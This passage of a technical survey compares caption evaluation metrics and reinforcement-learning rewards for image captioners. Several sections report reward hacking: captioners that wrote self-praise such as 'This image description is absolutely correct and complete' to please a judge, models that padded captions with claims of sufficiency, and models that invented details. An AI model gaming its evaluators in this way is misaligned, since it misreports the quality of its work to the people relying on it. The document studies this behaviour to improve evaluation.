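| SPICE | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| CIDEr | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| RefCLIPScore without the image | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

CLIPScore's advantage over CIDEr comes entirely from recall. It compares a caption with the image, so it gives credit for details that the reference writers overlooked. Comparing the caption's embedding with those of the references is better at catching mistakes. RefCLIPScore combines these strengths.

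Every metric's correlation with human fluency ratings was below 0.1. This does not prove that the metrics can't detect bad language, because at least 90% of the captions had no fluency penalty, and even a good measure of fluency can correlate weakly with ratings that barely vary. A better test would use captions whose fluency varies more.

### Fluency ratings of long captions

*VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test using long captions, which have more room for errors. Its benchmark, LongCap-Arena, has 7,805 images, each with a long human reference and a caption from one of ten models. The model captions average 101 words. More than a thousand crowd workers gave 32,246 ratings on five-point scales for descriptiveness (how thoroughly the caption covers the image), relevance (how correct it is) and fluency.

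Workers were instructed to judge fluency independently of accuracy. A caption gets 5 if it has at most one error, 3 if it has noticeable errors but is still understandable, and 1 if it is incomprehensible. Redundant phrases count as errors. At least three workers rated each caption, and the benchmark uses their average rating.

The table gives tau-c on the benchmark's two test sets, with the first set before the slash. The last row shows how well individual people agreed with the crowd average. Six new participants rated the captions, three on each set.

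| Metric | Descriptiveness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 28.6 / 32.0 | 2.4 / −10.1 | 25.5 / −3.5 |
| CIDEr | −7.0 / 4.0 | 6.7 / −3.4 | 4.4 / 1.9 |
| CLIPScore | 24.5 / 27.3 | 18.6 / 22.5 | 25.5 / 24.5 |
| CLIPScore, averaged over sentences | −8.6 / 12.8 | 11.5 / 27.5 | 3.2 / 28.4 |
| RefCLIPScore | 13.4 / 21.2 | 7.3 / 10.3 | 9.5 / 10.9 |
| GPT-4o, no references | 54.1 / 43.6 | 36.8 / 37.3 | 20.9 / 25.2 |
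| One person | 56.1 / 48.9 | 46.6 / 52.6 | 24.5 / 24.4 |

The two test sets contain only 206 captions in total. With about a hundred captions per set, scores unrelated to fluency would often show correlations with it of up to about 13 in either direction by chance. CIDEr's correlations with fluency are therefore indistinguishable from zero. BLEU's correlation of 25.5 on the first set is higher than chance would usually produce, but it disappeared on the second set, so BLEU is not a dependable guide to fluency either.

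CLIPScore did better, with about 25 on both sets. This matches the average person's agreement with the crowd, which could mean that CLIPScore measures fluency as well as a person does.

### What the low human agreement means

The comparison with people is misleading because people agreed so poorly about fluency. Their ratings of descriptiveness and relevance matched the crowd average about twice as well. (Matsuda and colleagues give slightly different figures for fluency in their text, 28.1 and 23.4, but the conclusion is the same.)

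Ties explain part of the low figure. With tau-b, the participants' agreement on fluency rises from about 24 to 32 on the first set and 31 on the second, while their agreement on descriptiveness falls slightly. We would expect this if many captions received the same fluency score. Nearly all the captions are readable, so the remaining differences in fluency are small, and one rater may take a point off for a repeated idea that another does not notice.

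A correlation of 25 can therefore come from a person who judges fluency itself but with a lot of noise, or from a metric that consistently measures something else that correlates with fluency. The correlation alone doesn't show which, so equal figures don't make CLIPScore a substitute for a human judge of fluency.

People can agree more when they compare two captions than when they rate one at a time. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?*, tried both methods on captions of sound recordings, asking people to consider accuracy and fluency together. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On captions from the Clotho dataset, kappa was 0.18 for ratings from 1 to 4 and 0.48 for choices between two captions. On captions from AudioCaps, it was 0.23 for ratings and 0.33 for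 choices.

### Why CLIPScore can agree with fluency ratings

Suppose a benchmark contains captions from a strong model, which is usually accurate and fluent, and a weak one, which makes mistakes in both accuracy and fluency. A metric based only on nouns would tend to score the strong model's captions higher, so its scores would correlate with fluency even if it gave a scrambled caption the same score as the original.

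The ICBench benchmark, from *ITIScore* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), shows how closely the two qualities go together. It covers 2,040 images and ten multimodal models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and LLaVA. Each model wrote a short and a long caption for every image, 40,800 in total. Fifteen people rated each caption for fluency, relevance, and either conciseness or completeness.

The ten models rank almost identically on average fluency and average relevance. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages, is 0.95 for short captions and 0.99 for long ones. A metric that measured only relevance would therefore also get much of the fluency ranking right.

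This overlap does not fully explain CLIPScore's results on individual captions, given here as tau-b.

| Metric | Fluency, short | Relevance, short | Fluency, long | Relevance, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 32.2 | 18.4 | 29.8 | 7.1 |
| CLIPScore | 35.4 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 10.0 |
| PAC-S | 40.5 | 21.4 | 32.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 52.2 | 46.8 | 49.8 | 45.4 |

CLIPScore's correlation with fluency is nearly twice as high as its correlation with relevance for short captions, and three times as high for long ones. If CLIPScore tracked fluency only through relevance, its correlation with relevance should be the higher of the two. Xu and colleagues do not explain why it is lower.

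CLIPScore may have some real sensitivity to language, since CLIP scores an intact caption above its scrambled version more often than chance. But this can't be the whole explanation for long captions, because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). It would normally process little more than half of a 100-word caption, and errors after that point could not affect the score.

The fluency ratings may also measure more than fluency. In ICBench, the average fluency rating for short captions ranges from 47 for LLaVA to 80 for GPT-5, a gap of about two standard deviations on the raters' own scales. This gap is surprisingly large, since these models seldom write ungrammatical short sentences. The same people rated fluency and relevance while looking at the image, so a good overall impression could have raised both scores.

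Xu and colleagues report a correlation of only 6.2 between CLIPScore and fluency on MMHE, another set of human ratings. This figure needs some caution because they appear to have dropped the minus signs from the LongCap-Arena results in the same table before averaging.

A clearer test would compare captions by the same model, so that differences between models could not produce the correlation. Neither Matsuda and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report this comparison. The experiments that train captioners on CLIPScore are more informative, because fluency and image match moved in opposite directions and CLIPScore moved with image match.

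### Scores trained on fluency ratings

Matsuda and colleagues used the LongCap-Arena ratings to train VELA, a metric that scores descriptiveness, relevance and fluency separately. A language model with three billion parameters processes the caption and its reference. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, embeds the caption and the image. A small trained layer turns both results into the three scores.

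VELA's correlation with fluency was 57.4 on the first test set and 39.0 on the second. To find out how each of VELA's two parts contributed to this correlation, Matsuda and colleagues trained versions with only one of them.

| Version | Fluency, first set | Fluency, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP only | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Language model only | 56.3 | 38.8 |
| Both | 57.4 | 39.0 |

Nearly all of VELA's ability to predict fluency comes from the part that doesn't receive the image. Long-CLIP's embeddings helped little, even though VELA was trained on the fluency ratings. This is further evidence that CLIPScore's correlation of 25 comes mostly from something other than grammar.

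VELA agreed with the crowd average far better than the six participants did, and Matsuda and colleagues call this performance superhuman. Unlike the participants, VELA had been trained on thousands of ratings collected in the same way. Predicting a crowd's average opinion is also easier for a consistent program than for a single person with personal habits. The result shows that VELA is good at predicting these ratings, but not that it detects errors people miss.

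VELA's advantage over GPT-4o also depends partly on the statistic. On the second set, VELA leads by 39.0 to 25.2 in tau-c, but GPT-4o without references is slightly ahead in tau-b, by 39.3 to 38.7. On the first set, VELA leads by a wide margin in both statistics.

In one printed example, a description of a stadium repeated itself. Human raters and VELA both gave it 0.5 for fluency on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o gave it 1.

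VELA takes about 260 milliseconds per caption, compared with 26 for CLIPScore and about 1,900 for GPT-4o. Training took roughly three hours on one graphics card, so most of the effort goes into collecting the ratings. VELA also works without references, though it does slightly worse on fluency (56.4 and 33.4). Because it was trained mostly on long captions, it sometimes misjudges short ones, so it may be unreliable for evaluating COCO captioners.

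ITIScore, which Xu and colleagues propose, also learns from human ratings, but it adds a picture generated from the caption. A multimodal model receives the original image, the generated picture and the caption. Details that the caption leaves out or gets wrong should show up as differences between the two pictures. The model stays fixed, and only a small network that turns its output into scores learns from the ratings.

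On ICBench, ITIScore's correlation with human ratings of fluency was 64.5 for short captions and 65.4 for long ones. For short captions, the same multimodal model scored 47.6 before any training, with or without the generated picture. Training on ratings raised this to 60.1 without the picture and 64.5 with it, so most of the improvement came from the ratings.

The picture helps little with fluency, probably because a generator can draw the same scene from a clumsy caption as from a polished one. ITIScore also takes a lot of computation, because every caption needs a new image and a pass through a model with eight billion parameters. Its correlation with fluency fell to 42.3 on LongCap-Arena, whose ratings it had not trained on, so some of what it learned was evidently specific to ICBench's captions and raters.

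### A penalty for unusual grammar

SMURF scores language without using fluency ratings. It combines three parts: a comparison of the caption's content words with the references, a reward for distinctive vocabulary ("Schnauzer" instead of "dog"), and a penalty for unusual grammar. The grammar score uses DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Feinglass and Yang assume that unfamiliar language makes more information flow through the network's attention layers, and the grammar score falls as this flow increases.

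They standardise the score so that human COCO captions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $z$ is a caption's standardised score, the penalty is

$$G = \min(z + 1.96,\ 0)$$

A caption with a score of −1.5 loses nothing, while one with −2.5 loses 0.54. If the scores follow a bell curve, only the most unusual 2.5% of human captions would lose anything. The penalty is meant to catch badly formed captions without punishing ordinary variation.

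Feinglass and Yang tested the BERT-based grammar score on English learners' essays corrected by 12 automatic systems. Its correlation with human judgements of the systems was 0.91. But when they replaced words in ordinary sentences with random ones, the score reflected the extent of the damage only until about 10% of the words had changed, which is one word in a ten-word caption. The score may therefore be least reliable for the worst captions, such as those with a dozen repeated words.

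On COCO, the total grammar penalty was 44.9 for human captions, 7.5 for the M² Transformer, 7.6 for X-Transformer and 4.5 for a Google captioner from 2015. Human captions do contain mistakes, as THumB also found, but the penalty is for unusual language, so it may also apply to correct but original sentences.

SMURF's penalties for the M² Transformer and X-Transformer are nearly equal, although the M² Transformer's should have been much larger because its public code left the end token out of the reward. This suggests that SMURF does not detect unfinished endings, but the evidence is indirect because Feinglass and Yang do not count them. A caption that breaks off after "on a" is made of very typical phrases, and only its last word is out of place.

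SMURF takes little compute because it needs only two small language models, and its grammar part uses no references. It is less clear whether the full metric agrees with people better than its content comparison alone. On the similarity judgements that Vedantam and colleagues collected to test CIDEr, the content comparison matched people's choices 78.7% of the time and the full metric 77.1%. The full metric did better only when a human wrote one sentence and a machine wrote the other (91.2% against 89.6%). These people judged similarity, not quality, so detecting bad grammar does little to improve a metric's result on this test.

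### A detector for specific errors

Audio captioners make many of the same mistakes as image captioners. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference caption is "Paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background". One candidate wrongly mentions wind and ends with "followed by a female speaking". Adding the meaningless words "and in the" raised its BLEU-1 from 0.33 to 0.45 and its CIDEr from 0.41 to 0.64, but left its SPICE at 0.44.

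Zhou and colleagues read the output of several captioners and listed five common errors:

- an unfinished sentence, as in "a woman is giving a speech and a"
- a repeated event, as in "music plays followed by music playing"
- a repeated adverb, as in "sheep bleats nearby several times nearby"
- a missing conjunction, as in "people speaking a train horn blows"
- a missing verb, as in "food sizzles and a pan"

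They then wrote rules that add these errors to correct captions, and trained BERT to tell the damaged captions from the originals. To imitate unfinished sentences, they used endings common in real faulty captions, such as "and a". The random edits used to train the grammar head for CLIPScore seldom produced such endings.

If the detector estimates a probability above 0.9 that a caption contains a fluency error, the program divides the caption's score by ten. The broken caption's CIDEr would then fall from 0.64 to 0.064, well below the complete version's 0.41. However, the penalty doesn't account for errors of content. An accurate paraphrase of the reference gets a CIDEr of only 0.11, so the complete caption about wind would still score higher.

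The penalty works with any metric. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 3,421 pairs of captions, counting how often the metric gave the higher score to the caption that people preferred. Sentence-BERT, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings, did best. They combined it with the detector and named the result FENSE.

| Metric | AudioCaps, no penalty | AudioCaps, with penalty | Clotho, no penalty | Clotho, with penalty |
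|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 62.4% | 75.3% | 59.0% | 68.2% |
| SPICE | 59.7% | 62.8% | 56.3% | 62.1% |
| Sentence-BERT | 79.6% | 85.3% | 71.8% | 75.7% |

All three metrics improved, including Sentence-BERT, so a separate check on language is still needed even with a better measure of meaning. The gain came almost entirely from pairs that included a machine-written caption. FENSE raised Sentence-BERT's accuracy on AudioCaps from 73.6% to 84.6% when machines wrote both captions, but by only half a point when both were correct human captions.

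Zhou and colleagues checked 723 machine-written captions by hand and found that 96.8% of those the detector flagged were faulty, but that it missed about a quarter of the faulty captions. One repeated adverb also gets the same penalty as a sentence that makes no sense. The detector is small and needs no human ratings, but someone has to study a captioner's mistakes and write rules for them. An image-captioning version would need new rules and training, and a captioner trained against it could still learn errors the rules don't cover.

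FENSE also matched human judgments of which audio captioners were best on Clotho. A simple system that finds the most similar training recording and reuses its human caption came first in both rankings, though SPICE ranked it last. A captioner trained further by reinforcement learning came last in both, although its design had come second in a recent challenge scored with CIDEr and SPICE. People preferred a captioner with the same architecture but without this extra training.

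## Long captions from multimodal models

A fluent caption can get a CIDEr score near zero. This happens when a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text as input, writes a paragraph about a picture and the references are COCO's ten-word sentences.

Sarto and colleagues also scored captions from already trained models on COCO's test images. For comparison with human captions, they scored one of each image's five references, chosen at random as the candidate. The table gives some of the results. Its last row repeats the scores of the captioner they trained on CLIPScore, whose captions repeated 12 words on average.

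| Captions by | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE | Polos | RefCLIPScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 31.4 | 97.2 | 18.1 | 0.585 | 0.779 | 0.715 |
| Up-Down | 36.7 | 122.7 | 21.5 | 0.640 | 0.804 | 0.740 |
| BLIP-2 | 43.8 | 146.0 | 25.2 | 0.716 | 0.838 | 0.782 |
| People | – | 87.6 | 21.0 | 0.654 | 0.822 | 0.782 |
| ShareGPT4V | 3.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.650 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Captioner trained on CLIPScore | 12.1 | 1.1 | 20.0 | 0.635 | 0.767 | 0.844 |

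The scores of ShareGPT4V, a multimodal model built to write detailed descriptions, are hard to tell apart from those of the broken captioner. Both have a CIDEr of about zero and a CLIPScore well above that of human captions. Their RefCLIPScores differ by 0.004, and their similarities to the closest reference, estimated from the average scores, are almost the same (0.71 and 0.70). On Polos, the metric trained on human ratings, ShareGPT4V scores only 0.015 higher. A count of repeated phrases would probably have separated the two, but the comparison of finished models does not include one.

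Human captions are about as long as the references, but they also scored poorly on CIDEr, below the 2015 system Show and Tell, because people choose different words and mention different details. On CLIPScore, human captions tied with BLIP-2, which scored 58 points higher than they did on CIDEr after training on COCO's captions.

### Why CIDEr-D falls to zero

For a caption 30 words longer than a reference, CIDEr-D's length penalty is $e^{-30^2/72}$, or $e^{-12.5}$, which multiplies the score by about 0.000004. The maximum score on the scale used in papers is 1,000, so even if its wording matched perfectly, this caption could score no more than 0.004, which would appear as 0.0 in a results table.

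By the same calculation, any caption at least 27 words longer than every reference gets a printed score of 0.0. If the references are ten words long, a caption of two or three sentences is long enough to score 0.0. An accurate paragraph then gets the same score as an invented one, however well either is written.

Longer references do not fully solve the problem, because the penalty depends on the number of extra words rather than their proportion. A 180-word caption would still score 0.0 against a 150-word reference. This may partly explain why CIDEr's correlations with fluency were indistinguishable from zero on the long captions of LongCap-Arena.

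BLEU-4 has no penalty for long captions, but short references contain few n-grams to match, so most of a long caption counts as error. SPICE scores also fall, because every correct object that the references omit lowers precision.

### CLIP's limit of 77 tokens

CLIPScore can't take in all of a long caption because CLIP has a limit of 77 tokens. Two tokens mark the start and end of the text, and the other 75 hold roughly 55 to 60 English words. The caption's embedding comes from the end marker, which combines information from the tokens before it. If a caption is too long, the program cuts it and puts the end marker at the cut.

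Text after the cutoff doesn't affect a caption's CLIPScore, even if it mentions a dog that isn't in the image, repeats a paragraph or stops mid-phrase. If CLIPScore were the reward in self-critical training, only the text before the cutoff would determine whether training reinforced the rest.

Current captions are far longer than CLIP's input limit. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent models on 500 images. Average caption length ranged from 351 words for Qwen3.5 to 1,511 for the paper's own model. CLIP would process about a sixth of the shorter caption and 4% of the longer one.

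The limit also affects metrics that use CLIP in their training. Sarto and colleagues tried replacing BLIP, which wrote the extra captions for PAC-S++, with two newer models. The metric's average gain over the older PAC-S shrank from 0.78 points to 0.47 with one and 0.64 with the other. They suggest this is because the newer models write longer captions, which CLIP then cuts short.

One workaround is to split the caption into sentences, compute a CLIPScore for each and take the average. Every sentence then counts, but extra detail can lower the score. Suppose "A surfer rides a wave" scores 0.80 and a true second sentence about the clouds scores 0.60. The average is 0.70, so the fuller caption scores lower than its first sentence alone. Repeating the first sentence instead would keep the score at 0.80. Splitting also removes context, so the "it" in "It is white with a red stripe" no longer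 has a noun to refer to. On one of LongCap-Arena's test sets, CLIPScore no longer agreed with ratings of detail once it was averaged over sentences.

Long-CLIP raises the limit to 248 tokens, or about 190 words. This covers a typical LongCap-Arena caption but only about half of a 351-word one. The VELA experiments also showed that the higher limit doesn't make the encoder good at evaluating language.

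### Comparing captions with a judge model

Many recent papers use a multimodal model as a judge instead. In the CapArena benchmark (2025), the judge receives an image with two captions and decides which is better. *CCCaption* describes a version with 600 such comparisons against three fixed opponents, where a caption gets 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The paper reports that the resulting model rankings correlate highly with human preferences.

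Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, consider CapArena the automatic caption metric closest to human judgement. They report ROUGE-L, METEOR and BLEU only for completeness, because these correlate weakly with human judgement of open-ended captions.

CapArena tells the judge to consider precision, important content and invented objects, and to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired person. It also tells the judge to ignore writing style, caption length and grammatical variations. A high win rate is therefore evidence of better content, but it is a poor measure of fluency unless the language is bad enough to obscure the meaning.

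A judge can also rank models well but be unreliable on single captions. Lu and colleagues compared scores from the judge model they use for training with human rankings of captions by five models. The same model came first on average in both. On individual images, the scores and rankings agreed on the better of two captions only 61.1% of the time, even with ties counted as agreement, compared with about 50% for guessing. For one pair of models, agreement was 49.3%, though people ranked those two nearly equally. The people in this study marked missing and incorrect facts, so the agreement figures do not cover fluency either.

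### Four rewards for detailed captions

Huang and colleagues compared four rewards for writing long captions. They trained Qwen models with two, three and seven billion parameters on about 50,000 images at a time. In one dataset, PixMoCap, people described each image aloud and a language model tidied the text. In the other, DenseFusion, GPT-4V wrote the references.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works much like SCST. The model writes four captions for an image, and training makes a caption more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. The rewards were:

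- ROUGE-L, computed against the reference
- a grade from 0 to 10 by a judge model that receives the image and the caption
- the same kind of grade, with the reference also shown to the judge
- the share of an image-specific checklist, or rubric, that the caption satisfies

To make a rubric, five multimodal models describe the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro then finds details that at least three of them include but the model in training missed or got wrong. Each detail becomes a pass-or-fail criterion with a weight $w_m$ of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how serious the mistake is. During training, a small language model checks the caption against every criterion, and the reward is

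$$G = \frac{\sum_m w_m y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

where $y_m$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a caption that passes the first and third criteria gets 4/6, or 0.67.

The table gives results on PixMoCap. "Wins" is the percentage of CapArena comparisons won against the same model before this training.

| Reward | Wins, 7B | ROUGE-L, 7B | BLEU-4, 7B | Wins, 3B | ROUGE-L, 3B | BLEU-4, 3B |
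|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 23.2 | 8.1 | 50.0 | 21.8 | 6.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 59.6 | 24.7 | 9.5 | 54.0 | 24.3 | 9.1 |
| Judge's grade | 66.2 | 23.6 | 7.6 | 64.0 | 23.1 | 7.6 |
| Judge's grade, with reference | 67.2 | 22.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Rubric | 70.8 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 68.6 | 23.3 | 8.1 |

The rubric reward came first at both sizes, but small differences mean little. In a separate set of experiments, Huang and colleagues list four results for their final 3B configuration, with win rates ranging from 66.4% to 69.0%.

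The 3B model trained on the judge's grade with a reference won only 7.8% of comparisons with the version from before this training. On most test images, it wrote praise instead of describing the picture, such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The 2B model did the same and won 9.0%, while the 7B model trained on this reward improved.

The grading criteria were accuracy, completeness and writing quality. The judge apparently counted a caption's claims to meet these criteria as evidence that it did. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, because training produced worse captions than the starting model's. Unlike the captions from the collapse under CLIPScore, these are written in complete, grammatical sentences.

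### Do word overlap and preference move together?

Word-overlap scores identified the self-praising captions, whose BLEU-4 fell almost to zero. Among the models that still described the image, the scores predicted win rate poorly. At 7B, the model trained with the ROUGE-L reward had the highest ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 but the lowest win rate of the four rewards. The model rewarded with the judge's grade with a reference had the lowest overlap scores and the second-highest win rate.

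METEOR was somewhat better at 7B, where it rose with every reward that improved the win rate. But at 2B on PixMoCap, the rubric reward raised the win rate to 61.6% and lowered METEOR from 17.2 to 16.2.

The metrics and the pairwise comparisons disagree most clearly on the 2B model trained with the ROUGE-L reward on DenseFusion. Its ROUGE-L rose from 27.0 to 28.1, but it won only 40.8% of comparisons with the original model. Its score on SPECS, a metric built on Long-CLIP to score the details in long captions, also rose, from 67.5 to 72.5, so a newer embedding metric can be wrong in the same way as ROUGE-L.

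Huang and colleagues also tested CapRL-3B, another captioner trained by reinforcement learning, and its SPECS score was exactly 0.00 on both datasets. They call this a collapse, but on PixMoCap the model won 59.4% of comparisons with the Qwen model it was built from and had a higher METEOR score than any other 3B model. A technical failure, such as captions too long for the encoder, explains the zeros more plausibly than worthless captions do.

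### Rewarding captions that answer questions

Judge models can also push captions to become extremely short or long. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried two judges as rewards for a 3B Qwen model. The first, UnifiedReward, was trained on many captions of the kind used to generate images, which tend to be short and name only the main objects. Under this reward, captions kept shrinking until the model wrote only ":description". The second judge was the 3B Qwen model itself. It gave long passages high scores, so the captioner learned to write long text that had little to do with the image.

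Yang and colleagues replaced the grade with a test of usefulness. For each image, other models write multiple-choice questions. The program keeps a question only if a multimodal model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. In training, a language model receives the caption but not the image and answers eight randomly drawn questions, with the answer options shuffled each time. If it gets six right, the caption's reward is 0.75.

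They evaluated the captions in much the same way, by having a text-only model answer questions from eleven benchmarks.

| Captioner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% |
| Trained on UnifiedReward's grades | 38.4% |
| Trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's grades | 42.5% |
| Trained on question answering | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.3% |

This test closely resembles the training, so it favours the question-answering reward. On a benchmark with other measures, coverage of the image rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5, so most of the improvement was in detail.

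The reward does not directly measure how well a caption is written. A language model can answer "What color is the frisbee?" from the words "frisbee red" as easily as from a full sentence. The reward also favours longer captions, since they are more likely to contain the answer. Without a limit on length, captions grew during training until the program had to cut off more than 30% of them.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a length term, which gives a full point to captions of up to 2,048 tokens and then falls steadily to zero at 3,072. This prevents excessively long captions but does not discourage padding in a caption of a thousand words.

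Huang and colleagues found that CapRL-3B, trained with the earlier version of this reward, often padded the end of its captions with a claim that they contained enough information to answer any question. The reward does not penalise such sentences, even though they do not help answer any question.

Invented details are a more serious problem. In an experiment in *CCCaption*, the question-answering reward kept rising late in training while the captions became less accurate. If no question covers a detail, the reward doesn't penalize the captioner for inventing it. The separate correctness reward in *CCCaption* is meant to prevent this.

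### Which rewards score the writing

Few of these rewards treat the quality of the text as a separate goal.

| Reward | What it scores | Weight given to writing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grade | Accuracy, completeness and writing in one number | Not specified |
| *RubiCap* | Image-specific criteria | Only if the rubric includes a point about style, normally at the lowest weight |
| *CapRL++* | Answers to questions, plus length | None, apart from the length limit |
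| *CCCaption* | Completeness and correctness | None |
| *VCap* | Correctness, completeness and text quality | One tenth of the maximum reward |

VCap's judge compares each caption with both the image and a reference caption, then gives three scores from 0 to 10. The reward is

$$r = 0.05\,s_{\text{corr}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{comp}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{txt}}$$

The text score, $s_{\text{txt}}$, covers fluency, coherence and conciseness. It also penalises captions that comment on their own quality, which addresses the self-praise problem. But one extra point for completeness is worth as much as four points for text quality, so a captioner can still raise its overall score by adding facts in clumsy or wordy sentences.

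Lu and colleagues retrained the model without the text score, and its average results fell by only 0.1 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on another. They take this as support for giving the text score a small weight. However, the benchmarks mainly measure how complete and accurate the captions are, so they could miss a decline in the writing.

Although conciseness is part of the reward, VCap's captions are three to four times as long as the other models' captions in the comparison. People confirmed fewer missing facts in VCap's captions than in any other model's, and fewer incorrect facts than in all but one model's. The evaluation did not measure whether readers wanted 1,511 words about a picture.

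Huang and colleagues tested a reward that mostly concerns the writing, replacing the rubrics with four fixed criteria: fluency, conciseness, no self-praise, and a combination of coherence and informativeness. With this reward, the 3B model's win rate was 55.6%, compared with 67.6% with the rubrics. Rewarding good writing evidently does not train a model to identify more of what is in the image. It is unclear whether the writing improved, because CapArena's judge ignores style and grammar.

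### How the language fails now

Multimodal models still produce some ungrammatical captions. The output ":description" is not a sentence, and captions cut off at a length limit can end mid-phrase, like those of older captioners. In Huang and colleagues' human study, annotators noticed that the original 7B Qwen model usually put Chinese, Japanese or Arabic text into its English captions.

Most of the reported problems, though, are self-praise, needless closing remarks, excessive length and unsupported detail. The annotators also complained that a 32B model split its descriptions into headings and nested bullet points, which made them hard to read. They preferred the rubric-trained 7B model's captions to the 32B model's in 70% of comparisons and to a 72B model's in 61%. These were overall preferences, so they do not measure fluency separately.

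The usual error counts work poorly for long captions. %Incorrect does not flag self-praise, because it ends in a complete sentence. Rep-1 rises with length even in good writing, and Rep-4 misses a paragraph that repeats a point in different words.

Judges can score clarity separately. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rank captions from five sources, its clarity score covered grammar, vagueness and redundancy, and the rubric-trained 7B model matched the 72B model on it. In the total score, however, each point of clarity counted for a third of a point, while each point of invented content subtracted 1.5. A caption could therefore lose four points for clarity and still score higher overall if it avoided one point for invented content.
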